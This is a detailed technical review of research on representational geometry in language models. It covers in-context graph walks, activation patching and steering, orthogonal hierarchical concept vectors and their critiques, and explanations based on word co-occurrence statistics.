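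If the rings supply exactly equal shares of the prompt, a plot of the first two components may show a mixture of them. If one ring supplies more, the first two components show its plane. A grid and a ring wouldn't separate this neatly, but if their arrangements are unrelated, the patterns that change gradually across one should be largely unrelated to those that change gradually across the other. Averaging neighbours from two graphs therefore doesn't blend their maps into one.

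Copying doesn't necessarily blend the predictions either. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can compare the last several words with earlier passages and give more weight to passages that match in more places. In the middle of a ring segment, the best matches will mostly come from earlier ring segments, so such a circuit would favour neighbours on the ring without representing the ring.

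The same point weakens an argument based on accuracy. Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted a model in which a more complex graph needs more evidence, measuring complexity by the length of a list of links (96 bits for the grid and 64 for the ring). They found this complexity penalty and argue that copying can't explain it. But with only two graphs, the penalty is the difference between their starting biases divided by 32, the difference in bits. Anything that makes the grid harder would produce it. For example, a ring offers fewer possible continuations, so long passages repeat sooner, which would help a circuit that uses longer matches.

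### Patching and steering between the graphs

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also intervened in the model. They built 200 pairs of prompts, one from each graph, that ended with the same word. They then copied the last activation from the "clean" prompt into the "corrupt" one and measured the preference

$$\Delta = \text{mean logit of clean-graph neighbours} - \text{mean logit of corrupt-graph neighbours}$$

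A logit is the score a model gives a word before turning the scores into probabilities. An effect of 0 means the preference didn't change, and 1 means it fully matched the preference on the clean prompt. The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

The activation might just replay links that the model had seen, so the researchers separately scored neighbours whose links never occurred in the corrupt prompt. The score was negative at layer 16 but reached 0.49 at layer 26 and 2.0 at layer 30. The researchers take this as evidence against simple replay.

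However, those links were missing only from the corrupt prompt. The copied activation came from the clean prompt, whose 1,400-word walk uses each of the grid's 24 links about 58 times. By layer 30 of 32, the activation mostly reflects the model's next-word prediction, so copying it transfers that prediction regardless of how the model produced it. The test could rule out replay only if the links were missing from both prompts.

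In the steering experiment, the steering vector was the average final activation for grid prompts minus that for ring prompts, and it was added to new ring prompts. At five times its normal strength, the vector moved the preference 0.449 of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it 0.019, and a vector built from shuffled graph labels moved it −0.006. These are good controls, and they show that the two kinds of prompt leave a consistent difference that affects the output. At normal strength, though, the effect was only 0.087.

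The difference could reflect word frequency, which is much simpler than a graph. Every word is equally common on a ring, but the grid's middle words appear twice as often as its corner words. If the words kept their places across prompts, the vector could make the grid's middle words more likely. That would favour grid neighbours on average without representing any links. It would also fit the finding that the vector had little effect on specific unseen links.

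Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies and infers structure. Their results are consistent with this, but copying and word frequency could explain most of them.

### Walks over hidden nodes

To make copying less useful, *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns four words with similar meanings to each node of a 4×4 grid. One node might have four animals and a neighbouring node four foods. For each node the walk visits, the prompt shows one of that node's four words, chosen at random.

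Using four words per node instead of one gives the model much less evidence about each pair of neighbouring words. With one word per node, the grid has 48 ordered pairs, and each occurs about 29 times in a 1,400-word walk. With four words per node, there are 768 pairs, and each occurs fewer than three times in a 2,048-word walk. The researchers also withheld some pairs. For example, the prompt might never contain *dog* followed by *bread*, even though other animals preceded *bread* and other foods followed *dog*.

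Gemma 2 27B still predicted the withheld pairs. The gap between its logits for neighbours and non-neighbours was 2.2 standard deviations larger than after a short prompt. The gap was 0.78 standard deviations smaller than for pairs the model had seen, so seeing the exact pair helped.

Approximate copying can explain this, although copying exact pairs can't. *Dog* and *cat* have similar activations from training, so if the prompt contained *cat bread*, an induction circuit that accepts close matches could predict *bread* after *dog*. The circuit would need only that similarity, not a representation of where animals are on the grid. Giving each node four unrelated words would prevent this, since the model would first have to learn from the walk which words share a node.

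Hosseini and colleagues also tried to rule out copying on an ordinary 6×6 grid by inserting the five-word test sequence once near the start of the prompt. This barely changed the logits, and they infer that the model doesn't rely on copying alone. But a walk of 1,024 words already uses each of the 60 links about 17 times, so a model that copies single steps would gain little from one more example.

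The researchers were mainly interested in the path that activations take from one word to the next. They measured the angle between successive steps and found that the path became straighter as the prompt got longer, including for the withheld pairs. Averaging over a word's occurrences can't explain this result, because the measure uses individual activations. Across five prompt lengths, straightness correlated at 0.99 with the logits for valid neighbours. However, any two quantities that rise steadily with prompt length will correlate strongly, and the researchers did not intervene on the path to see whether predictions changed.

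*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of such an intervention. It set the output of every induction head to zero in models tested on other artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion got much worse, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect. Repeating this with the withheld pairs would show whether Gemma's generalisation also depends on induction heads.

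Copying, elimination and similarity between words could together explain most of the open models' behaviour, although no test rules out some use of the map. The clearest sign that a model worked out relations from the walk comes from closed models, and outside researchers can't check whether those models have a map.

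## Right angles between parent and child concepts

In a graph walk, the researcher invents the links between words. A taxonomy such as WordNet already contains links, so a researcher can take all the words for animals and all the words for birds, compute one vector for each set, and compare the two vectors. This comparison doesn't need a prompt, because a language model stores a vector for every token it can output.

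In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Kiho Park (not the Park of the graph-walk experiments), Choe and colleagues claim that the vector for *animal* is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for *bird* and *animal*. They also claim that sibling categories such as *bird*, *mammal* and *fish* form simplices, a family of shapes that includes triangles and tetrahedra. The paper won first prize at a workshop in 2024, but critics later found the same geometric patterns with nonsense categories.

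### What the claim says

Suppose the vector for *animal* is (3, 0) and the vector for *bird* is (3, 4). Subtracting *animal* from *bird* leaves (0, 4), which is at right angles to *animal*. The *bird* and *animal* vectors themselves are not at right angles, since their cosine is 0.6. In this example, the *bird* vector is the *animal* vector plus a separate part that distinguishes birds from other animals.

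Adding the *animal* vector to the model's final activation should make all animal words more likely, without favouring birds over mammals. If the vector leaned towards *bird*, it would favour birds. Park and colleagues prove that the right angles follow if vectors with this property exist, though they don't expect training to produce perfect ones.

A simplex has one corner per category, so three categories give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron. The shape alone is very weak evidence for the theory, because any three points not in a line form a triangle. The theory also predicts that the words of each category gather near its corner, and that the whole triangle is at right angles to the *animal* vector.

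### Whitening and the estimator

The model scores a word $y$ after a text $x$ by taking the dot product of the final activation $\lambda(x)$ and the word's output vector $\gamma(y)$. Stretching all the output vectors in some direction and shrinking the activations to match would leave the model's predictions unchanged, but it would change the angles between the output vectors. Measuring these angles therefore requires choosing a coordinate system.

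Park and colleagues choose whitened coordinates:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big)$$

This transformation subtracts the average output vector and rescales the rest, so that the vectors vary equally in every direction across the vocabulary. They justify the choice with their earlier work, in which concepts that can vary independently of each other, such as a word's language and gender, should be at right angles.

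They then estimate a vector for each category $w$:

$$\bar\ell_w = \big(\tilde g_w^\top\, \mathbb{E}[g_w]\big)\,\tilde g_w, \qquad \tilde g_w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{+}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]}{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{+}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]\rVert}$$

Here $g_w$ is the whitened vector of a word drawn at random from the category. The formula is a variant of linear discriminant analysis and is meant to give a direction along which the category's words are far from the vocabulary average but close to one another. The score of a word $y$ is $g(y)^\top\bar\ell_w / \lVert\bar\ell_w\rVert^2$. The average score within the category is 1 by construction, and the theory predicts that every word in the category scores 1 and every other word scores 0.

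The main test used Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and represents them in 2,048 dimensions. For each WordNet entry, the researchers collected all the words below it in the hierarchy, including plurals and capitalised forms, and kept entries with at least 50 words. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between child and parent was close to 0 throughout. Results for nouns were similar in Llama 3 8B. Without whitening, the cosines in Gemma were not close to 0.

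### How word lists produce right angles

The cosine of two random vectors in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.02 for 2,048 dimensions. Two unrelated vectors will therefore be almost at right angles.

High dimension alone doesn't explain the result, because the parent appears on both sides of the comparison. If $c$ and $p$ are unrelated vectors of equal length, then $(c-p)^\top p$ is about $-\lVert p\rVert^2$, and the cosine between $c-p$ and $p$ is about $-1/\sqrt2$, or −0.71. Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category and found cosines far from 0, but this control is easy to pass because unrelated vectors are expected to give that result.

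Overlap between the word lists is a more likely cause of the right angles, since every bird word is also an animal word. In an appendix, Park and colleagues imagine a meaningless child category containing *dog*, *sandwich* and *running*, and a meaningless parent category that adds *France*, *scientist* and *diamond*. Suppose the six words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The dot product of the child and parent vectors is then 1/6, and so is the squared length of the parent vector. Subtracting one from the other gives 0, so the parent vector is perpendicular to the difference between the child and parent vectors.

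With averages, one can go further without assuming anything about the word vectors. If the children $c_i$ divide up the parent's words in proportions $w_i$, then $p = \sum_i w_i c_i$ and

$$\sum_i w_i\,(c_i - p)^\top p = p^\top p - p^\top p = 0$$

Individual children can lean towards the parent or away from it, but they have to balance out, so a mean near 0 over many children is almost guaranteed in any number of dimensions. Park and colleagues describe their estimator as similar to a plain average. The estimator also favours directions along which all animal words score about the same, which is most of what the right angle requires.

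They tested this explanation by shuffling the output vectors among the words, which destroys meaning but keeps the lists nested. The right angles remained. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that some of the child's words were missing from the parent's sample. The cosines stayed near 0 for the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

The same arithmetic with unrelated word vectors and plain averages predicts this number:

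| Word lists | Cosine for unrelated vectors |
|---|---|
| No shared words, lists of equal size | −0.71 |
| Child's words all in the parent's list | 0 |
| Child a third of the parent, separate 70% samples | −0.19 |
| Child a third of the parent, no shared words in the samples | −0.50 |

The real vectors' departure from −0.2 is good evidence of semantic structure. It means animal words have enough in common that the *animal* vector stays much the same regardless of which ones are sampled. But the gap is small because, on average, 70% of the child's sampled words are also in the parent's sample. Estimating parent and child from separate halves of the vocabulary would widen the gap to about 0.5.

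### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the original code on categories that should not have this geometry. One set had six emotions, including the opposites joy and sadness. Another had five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated words each, such as "random 1", which began with *toaster*, *penguin*, *jelly*, *cactus* and *submarine*. In another test, they kept the real animal categories but replaced Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

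All three produced plots like the original ones. The nonsense categories formed simplices, and so did animals with untrained vectors. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the right angles and shapes are a trivial consequence of whitening and high dimension.

Their argument about whitening is exact when the vocabulary has no more words than the vectors have dimensions. Put the word vectors in the rows of a table $X$. Leaving out the centring and a constant factor, the products between all pairs of whitened words are

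$$X\,(X^\top X)^{+}X^\top$$

If the word vectors are independent and there are no more of them than dimensions, this is the identity matrix. Every word is then at right angles to every other word, whatever the model has learned.

Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens, *a* to *f*, in six dimensions. They call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and the rest "rubes", and divide the bleggs into a "lant", a "nant" and a "blip". They then say that *blegg* is at right angles to *lant* minus *blegg*. This is wrong as written, because they define *blegg* as the sum of its three word vectors, which makes the dot product 1 − 3 = −2. Park and colleagues' scaling gives the average instead, which makes it 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Their point still holds after this correction, since a made-up hierarchy does satisfy the theorem.

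Gemma, however, has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions. Golechha and colleagues reply that most words will still be almost at right angles. On average, this must be true. If the whitened vectors have similar lengths, the typical cosine over the whole vocabulary is about $1/\sqrt d$ for any model, trained or not.

But an average over 256,000 words allows exceptions. The squared cosines between one word and all the others must add up to about 125. If 100 animal words all had cosines of 0.3 with one another, those cosines would contribute only about 9 to each word's total. Whitening therefore doesn't prevent animal words from clustering, and it can't make every category trivial in a model like Gemma.

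The nonsense plots look tidy mainly because they show the words that were used to build the vectors. When 100 unrelated word vectors in 2,048 dimensions are averaged, each word makes up a hundredth of the average, which is enough to give it a score of about 1, with a spread of $\sqrt{100/2048} \approx 0.22$. Words outside the list score about 0 with the same spread, so the two groups separate clearly even though the category means nothing. A reader of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* made a related objection to both sides. The mammal words help define both the *animal* and *mammal* axes, so it is hard to see how the plot could have looked different.

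### Joy and sadness

Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, and argued from their plot that the two were at right angles. One of the original paper's authors replied that the plot had no vector for joy, only vectors for sadness and for all emotions together. Using the critics' word lists, the author found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness. That is about ten times the chance level, and positive, as one would expect of two concepts that share a parent.

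The final version of the critique argues more narrowly that individual joy words should have negative scores for sadness, not scores around 0. Under Park and colleagues' definition, any word outside a category should score 0, so *bliss* gets the same sadness score as *hammer*. Golechha and colleagues object that this makes it impossible to steer a model in both directions along one axis. Park and colleagues' theory does offer a direction for this, but it is the difference between the *joy* and *sadness* vectors, not the *sadness* vector itself.

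### What the critique leaves standing

In the same reply, the author agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a revised version with the random parents, the shuffled vectors and the 70% samples. The critics acknowledged that the shuffled controls were much better, but in their final text they still call the results trivial and don't discuss the 70% samples. The original team restated all its claims, with the shuffled comparison, in an April 2025 conference talk.

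The test on held-out words is the best evidence against the strong form of the critique. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and used it to score the other 30%. The held-out words scored near 1 for most noun categories, and random words scored near 0. With shuffled vectors, the held-out words also scored near 0. A nonsense category should fail this test, because nothing about 70% of its words would help predict the rest.

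The test is still easier than it looks. The word lists include plurals and capitalised forms, so *dogs* may be in the test set when *dog* was in the training set. Shuffling doesn't control for this, because it separates *dog* from *dogs*. Shuffling also mixes parts of speech, so some of the contrast may come from the model grouping nouns together. Shuffling only among nouns and keeping all forms of a word together would fix both problems.

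The finding that siblings are similar also holds up. Categories close together in WordNet had similar vectors, and shuffling removed this similarity for siblings such as *bird* and *mammal*, which share few or no words. A parent and child remained somewhat similar after shuffling because they share words.

The intervention is much weaker evidence. Park and colleagues added the difference between the vectors for two parent categories to the model's final activation. They measured how this changed the log odds between words from the two parents, and between words from two child categories of one parent.

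| Vector added | Change between parents | Change between children |
|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The odds between the child concepts barely changed on average, as the theory predicts. But the spread of 1.22 means that the odds between an individual mammal word and a reptile word often changed by a factor of three or more. Because the intervention comes after the last layer, the change in log-odds is $\bar\ell_W^\top\big(g(y_1)-g(y_0)\big)$, where $\bar\ell_W$ is the added vector and $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two words. This change is the same for every prompt and can be computed without running the model, so the table measures the same geometry again. The bleggs would also pass this test, because adding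 *blegg* minus *rube* makes every blegg more likely relative to every rube and leaves the odds between *a* and *b* unchanged.

The word vectors contain information about WordNet's categories, but the right angles are poor evidence of this. Co-occurrence statistics are one possible source of that information.

### Random words from a chatbot

The nonsense categories also had a sampling problem, because Golechha and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for the words. When they posted the first version of the critique on a forum, a reader suggested that the words might not be random enough because the same process had generated them all.

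The published examples from the nonsense lists include *toaster*, *penguin*, *submarine*, *yo-yo*, *monocle* and *banjo*, all concrete, everyday, faintly comical English nouns. Gemma's vocabulary also contains verbs, names, word fragments and computer code. Compared with that vocabulary, the nonsense lists are closer to a real category, something like "objects that come to mind when someone asks for random objects". The five lists' vectors could therefore share a component, which would make the lists behave a little like siblings.

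The reader redrew the words at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random sets still formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. The pattern in the two-dimensional plot was also less clear than in the critics' version. These results support the critics on the simplices, but suggest that ChatGPT's choice of words made the nonsense sets look somewhat more orderly than randomly drawn words would.

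This was an informal look at plots, without measurements. The distance from the centre also depends on the length of the lists, since averaging more unrelated vectors gives a shorter vector. Random tokens are not ideal for comparison with animal words, because many tokens aren't nouns or even whole words. Drawing random nouns of similar frequency, in lists of the same length, would have avoided both ChatGPT's tendencies and this mismatch.

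Park and colleagues also used a chatbot, GPT-4, to generate the animal and plant words for their plots, because WordNet divides animals into unintuitive groups such as chordates. They then checked the words by hand. Using a chatbot is less of a problem for a real category, but it is likely to favour typical members, as people do. The large WordNet test doesn't depend on those lists.

### The same angles in 44 models

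In September 2026, Shang, Tang and colleagues reported in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* that the right angles appear in trained models generally. They studied 25 vision models and 19 language models, and represented each concept by the average activation of its members. They took the parents, children and siblings from WordNet, and whitened each model's activations.

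A child concept and its parent had an average cosine of 0.72. The difference vector, child minus parent, had a cosine of about 0 with the parent, and the difference vectors for two siblings had a cosine of −0.30. This pattern held at every layer. Shang and colleagues use it to help explain their main finding, that the direction from one concept to another is similar in different models.

As a control for the angles, they replaced the parent with a random unrelated concept:

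| Comparison | Parent | Random concept |
|---|---|---|
| Child and reference | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Child minus reference, and reference | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| Child minus reference, and sibling minus reference | −0.30 | 0.73 |

They take the contrast to show that the right angle isn't a generic property of arbitrary pairs of concepts. But any two unrelated vectors of equal length would give the same −0.71 ($-1/\sqrt2$). The control has the same weakness as Park and colleagues' random parents, and the paper has no control like their shuffled vectors.

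If a parent's average includes the members of its children, the balancing rule for averages also applies here. Shang and colleagues show the cosines for individual pairs in four models, and each distribution is symmetric around 0, roughly as the rule would produce from any data. The −0.30 could have a similar origin. When a parent is the average of $k$ equally large children, the children's differences from the parent add up to zero. If these differences are equally long, the average cosine between them is $-1/(k-1)$, or −0.33 for four children.

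Shang and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones only for their main finding, which doesn't depend on the right angles. Concept directions in pairs of trained language models had an average similarity of 0.91, while the untrained models scored near 0. To test the angles, they would need to assign members to concepts at random while keeping the children nested inside their parents, and measure how much the cosines for individual pairs spread around 0.

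## Word co-occurrence as an explanation of concept geometry

A pattern passes the checks for sampling artefacts if it appears with new words and new prompts, and disappears when researchers shuffle the model's vectors. Such a pattern is in the model, but co-occurrence statistics alone may explain it. *January* appears near *February* in text more often than near *July*, so a model that stores a compressed version of such counts will place *January* closer to *February* than to *July*.

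Better sampling wouldn't remove a pattern that comes from co-occurrence, because co-occurrence is a property of the training text. The relation would still be decodable, and the concepts would still have a certain arrangement. But co-occurrence weakens some explanations of the arrangement, for example that a circle of months shows the model has worked out that the calendar repeats, or that a tree-like arrangement shows a special mechanism for categories.

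### From counts to circles and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived several known shapes from counts alone. For each pair of words, they compared the probability $P_{ij}$ that the two appear within 16 words of each other with the probability $P_iP_j$ expected if they appeared independently:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

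The entry for a pair of words in the co-occurrence table is positive if the words appear together more often than chance would predict. Word2vec approximately learns the strongest patterns in this table. If pattern $\mu$ has strength $\lambda_\mu$ and takes the value $\phi_{i\mu}$ for word $i$, the word's coordinate along that pattern is $\phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}$.

The theory's main assumption is translation symmetry. Under it, for example, the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February have the same entry as August and September.

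The four seasons make a small example. Suppose each season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.4 with the seasons next to it, and 0 with the opposite season. The table then breaks down into these patterns:

| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Wave 1, cosine | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wave 1, sine | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 1.0 |
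| Wave 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

PCA removes the constant pattern. The next two patterns put winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. These two components account for 91% of the remaining variance. Symmetry guarantees that the patterns are waves, but it doesn't determine their order. The slowest wave comes first because neighbouring seasons have higher entries than opposite ones. If opposite seasons had the higher entries, wave 2 would be the strongest, and the first component would separate winter and summer from spring and autumn.

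The ring that neighbour mixing produces in a graph walk has the same mathematics, except that the averaging runs over one prompt rather than the counts running over a whole training corpus. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the two may be connected, because their theory also gives a square grid that is accurate in the centre and distorted at the edges, as in the graph-walk plots. They hypothesise that models compute something like co-occurrence statistics within the prompt, but they didn't test this.

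Years don't repeat, so the theory predicts an open curve instead of a circle. For places, it predicts that the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map, for example from east to west. A linear probe can recover a year or a latitude because a weighted sum of these wave-like patterns can approximate a straight line. The approximation improves as the probe gets more components.

The researchers built word vectors from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and compared them with activations from Gemma 2 2B. Months formed circles in both, and years formed the predicted curves. For the 48 contiguous US states, the components agreed well with those of a model in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres. Some departures from the theory also make sense, such as the kinks in the curves for years at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in unusual detail.

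The researchers adjusted some of the plots. They left out *May*, which is also a verb, when computing the components for the Wikipedia vectors. They also dropped Gemma's first component for states because it mainly separated two-token names, such as *New York*, from the rest. Both decisions are reasonable, but different choices would have changed the plots.

The explanation is very strong for the word vectors, since they contain only co-occurrence counts. For Gemma, the only evidence is that its representations have similar shapes. A model that had learned the calendar in some other way would also arrange the months in a circle, and the mathematical proofs don't cover language models. With the prompt *The month of the year is May*, the distortion caused by the verb *may* faded in Gemma's later layers, which can't happen with fixed vectors. The counts are therefore enough to produce the shapes,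 but Gemma might also use other information.

### Removing the months from each other's company

The months still form a circle when their co-occurrences with each other are removed, so the circle doesn't require months to appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues describe the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the co-occurrence table instead. They set every month–month probability to $P_iP_j$, which makes the corresponding entries of $M$ zero, and left the months' counts with other words unchanged. Deleting the sentences would have changed some of those counts too.

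The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the deleted entries. The researchers had erased only 144 of the 625 million entries in the table, which covered a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The missing information came from entries involving other words. *Ski* appears more often with *December* than with *August*, and *beach* appears more often with *August*, so the season affects a large part of the table.

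The circle also depends on the vectors having too few dimensions to reproduce the edited table exactly. In the idealised theory, vectors with one dimension per word would reproduce it exactly, including the zeros, and the circle would vanish. These vectors had 1,000 dimensions, so they could capture only the strongest patterns, including one produced by the seasons.

In a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers kept only the 12 months and ten seasonal words, and the circle still appeared. When they used the number words *one* to *seventeen* instead of the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order. The researchers had chosen the seasonal words because their vectors lined up with those of the months, so it isn't very surprising that these words reproduced the circle. But the experiment with the full vocabulary involved no such choice.

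Given this result, researchers can't rule out co-occurrence just by showing that two test words never appear together in the training text, because both may appear with the same other words.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries. A symmetry here is a set of changes that leave the co-occurrence table the same, such as moving every month forward by one. The type of symmetry determines which patterns can appear, while their strengths depend on the text. For the months of the year, the predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels.

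Their second example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Shifting all the chords by the same interval, or turning them upside down so that major and minor swap, gives the same set of 24 chords. A co-occurrence table with exactly these symmetries accounted for 82% of the variation in the real table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings accounted for nearly as much. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, in the order of the circle of fifths. The predicted positions matched the actual ones with a cosine of 0.98.

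The third example tests the theory on language models. Other researchers had found that large models arrange 188 stars and constellations roughly as on the celestial sphere when prompts ask which objects are near each other. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts a sphere plus finer patterns called spherical harmonics. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in the expected order in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the three-dimensional subspace of the first four components that best matched the true positions had a cosine of 0.92 with them, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled.

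To connect the model with text, the study used co-occurrence counts from astronomy books, which gave a cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. It kept only the four of 24 books whose counts correlated with positions in the sky at the 5% level. About one book in 20 would pass this test by chance, and choosing books this way favours the result. A general corpus 130 times the size showed no correlation. In simulations, matching the model took 32 to 64 times as much text of the right kind, which the model's training text plausibly contained.

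The model may also have learned the positions from catalogues of coordinates, and the prompts were about closeness. The finer patterns would appear in any representation in which similarity falls smoothly with angle, so they are good evidence that the model has the symmetry but weaker evidence that the symmetry came from co-occurrence.

### A tree from co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, applied the same approach to hypernymy. They first checked that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more. In Wikipedia, the average entry of the table fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps $d$ between two words:

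$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

This gives 0.57 for a word and its immediate category, 0.17 for pairs two steps apart and 0.05 for pairs three steps apart. The entries also fell with distance among pairs whose nearest shared category was at the same depth, so the trend isn't just due to some pairs sharing a more specific category.

For example, a tree of seven words could have *organism* at the top, *plant* and *animal* below it, *flower* and *tree* under *plant*, and *bird* and *fish* under *animal*. If every entry follows the formula exactly, we can calculate the strongest patterns.

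| Pattern | Strength |
|---|---|
| All seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |

The tree therefore splits from coarse to fine. Nava and Wyart prove that this happens for any regular binary tree if the table's entries are positive and fall with distance. Swapping the plant and animal branches leaves all the distances unchanged, so each of the table's patterns is either the same on both branches or opposite in sign. The top split involves more words than the splits below it, so its pattern is at least as strong as theirs.

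To test this on many trees, they sampled up to 5,000 binary trees of 15 words under each of 21 root words. They compared the strongest patterns in the real vectors with those from the formula, using the overlap

$$g(k) = \frac1k\,\lVert U_k^\top V_k\rVert^2$$

where the columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the $k$ strongest patterns in the data and in theory. The overlap is 1 if both sets span the same space and averages $k/15$ for random patterns. Comparing whole sets avoids a problem with ties. Flower against tree and bird against fish are equally strong, so real data may mix them, and neither would match if compared separately.

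One null baseline shuffled vectors across the whole vocabulary. A stricter one kept each tree's 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions within the tree, to control for the possibility that any 15 related words would score well. The overlap exceeded both baselines for word2vec-style vectors and for the output vectors of Gemma 2B. With seven-word trees, 144 root words qualified, and most exceeded the stricter baseline.

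The researchers filtered the words heavily, keeping only the 11,735 that were a single token in Gemma and had no competing meaning among the candidates. More importantly, the match was much weaker in the middle-layer activations of Gemma and Llama, measured with each word as the whole prompt. Output vectors are the part of a model most directly tied to predicting words, so one would expect them to resemble co-occurrence counts. The theory explains less about the activations in which a model would work out an answer.

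Vectors built from the formula alone also reproduced the nearly right angles between parent and child concepts, though nested word lists tend to produce those angles anyway. Nava and Wyart conclude that hierarchical geometry need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies, and their results support this. They end with the stronger claim that the organisation of word embeddings isn't driven by its function. Showing this for a language model would require changing the counts in the training text and retraining the model.

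### Mathematical concepts and which one contains the other

All the tables so far are symmetric. The entry for *bird* and *animal* is also the entry for *animal* and *bird*, so the counts have been used to explain only distance in the tree. In November 2026, Gangloff's *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* tested distance and direction separately. Gangloff used mathematics because its definitions determine which concept includes which. For example, every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field.

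The study covers 201 concepts, of which 101 are structures such as groups, rings and trees. The others include techniques, theorems and 18 specific objects such as the whole numbers. An inclusion graph has an arrow from one structure to another if every instance of the first is an instance of the second. A structure's ancestors are the more general structures reached by following the arrows.

For each concept, Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 90 short texts that use the concept. It was instructed not to name the concept, but it did so in 38% of the texts. Gangloff ran the texts through four other models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and took the activation at each text's last token. The concept vector $v_c$ is the average activation for the concept's texts minus the average over all concepts.

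The main measure is how strongly texts about concept $c$ point along the vector for $c'$, relative to texts about $c'$ itself:

$$r(c \to c') = \frac{\langle v_c, v_{c'}\rangle}{D(c')}$$

Here $D(c')$ is the average score of the texts about $c'$ on the vector for $c'$, which is recomputed without each text before scoring it. A text about fields is also about rings, so $r(\text{field} \to \text{ring})$ should be high, and higher than $r(\text{ring} \to \text{field})$.

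The ratio fell with distance in the graph. It was 0.72 to 0.85 for a structure's parent. In one model, it was 0.42 for ancestors three steps away and 0.26 for ancestors five steps away. But ancestors did not score reliably higher than unrelated structures at the same distance, and the ratio was not reliably higher in the right direction.

| Test | Concept vectors | Word statistics |
|---|---|---|
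| Ancestor scores above an unrelated structure at the same distance | 0.49 to 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Ratio is higher from specific to general than the reverse | 0.54 to 0.59 | 0.47 |

Chance is 0.5 in both rows, and all the confidence intervals include it, but they are wide. In the same model, ancestors had higher average ratios than unrelated structures at all three reported distances (for example, 0.34 against 0.22 at four steps), so a modest effect is still possible.

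The second test is also less demanding of the model than it appears. The ratios in the two directions have the same numerator, because an inner product doesn't depend on order. If the numerator is positive, comparing the ratios amounts to comparing $D(c)$ with $D(c')$, which are roughly the lengths of the two vectors. The test could therefore detect direction only if general concepts had shorter vectors than specific ones. A chance-level result means that this way of reading the vectors misses the direction, though another way might still find it.

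### The word-statistics baseline

The last column of the table comes from a baseline that doesn't use a model's activations. Gangloff removed common words such as *the* and *of* from the texts, then gave every remaining word or pair of adjacent words $u$ a weight in text $t$:

$$x_u(t) = \big(1+\log n_u(t)\big)\left(1+\log\frac{1+N}{1+d_u}\right)$$

In this formula, $n_u(t)$ is the number of times $u$ occurs in the text, $d_u$ is the number of texts that contain it, and $N$ is the total number of texts. The weight is zero if $u$ doesn't occur. Words that are frequent in one text and rare elsewhere get the most weight. Gangloff then compressed each text's list of weights to 512 numbers, so that texts on the same subject get similar numbers even if they share few words. Gangloff built concept vectors from these numbers in the usual way.

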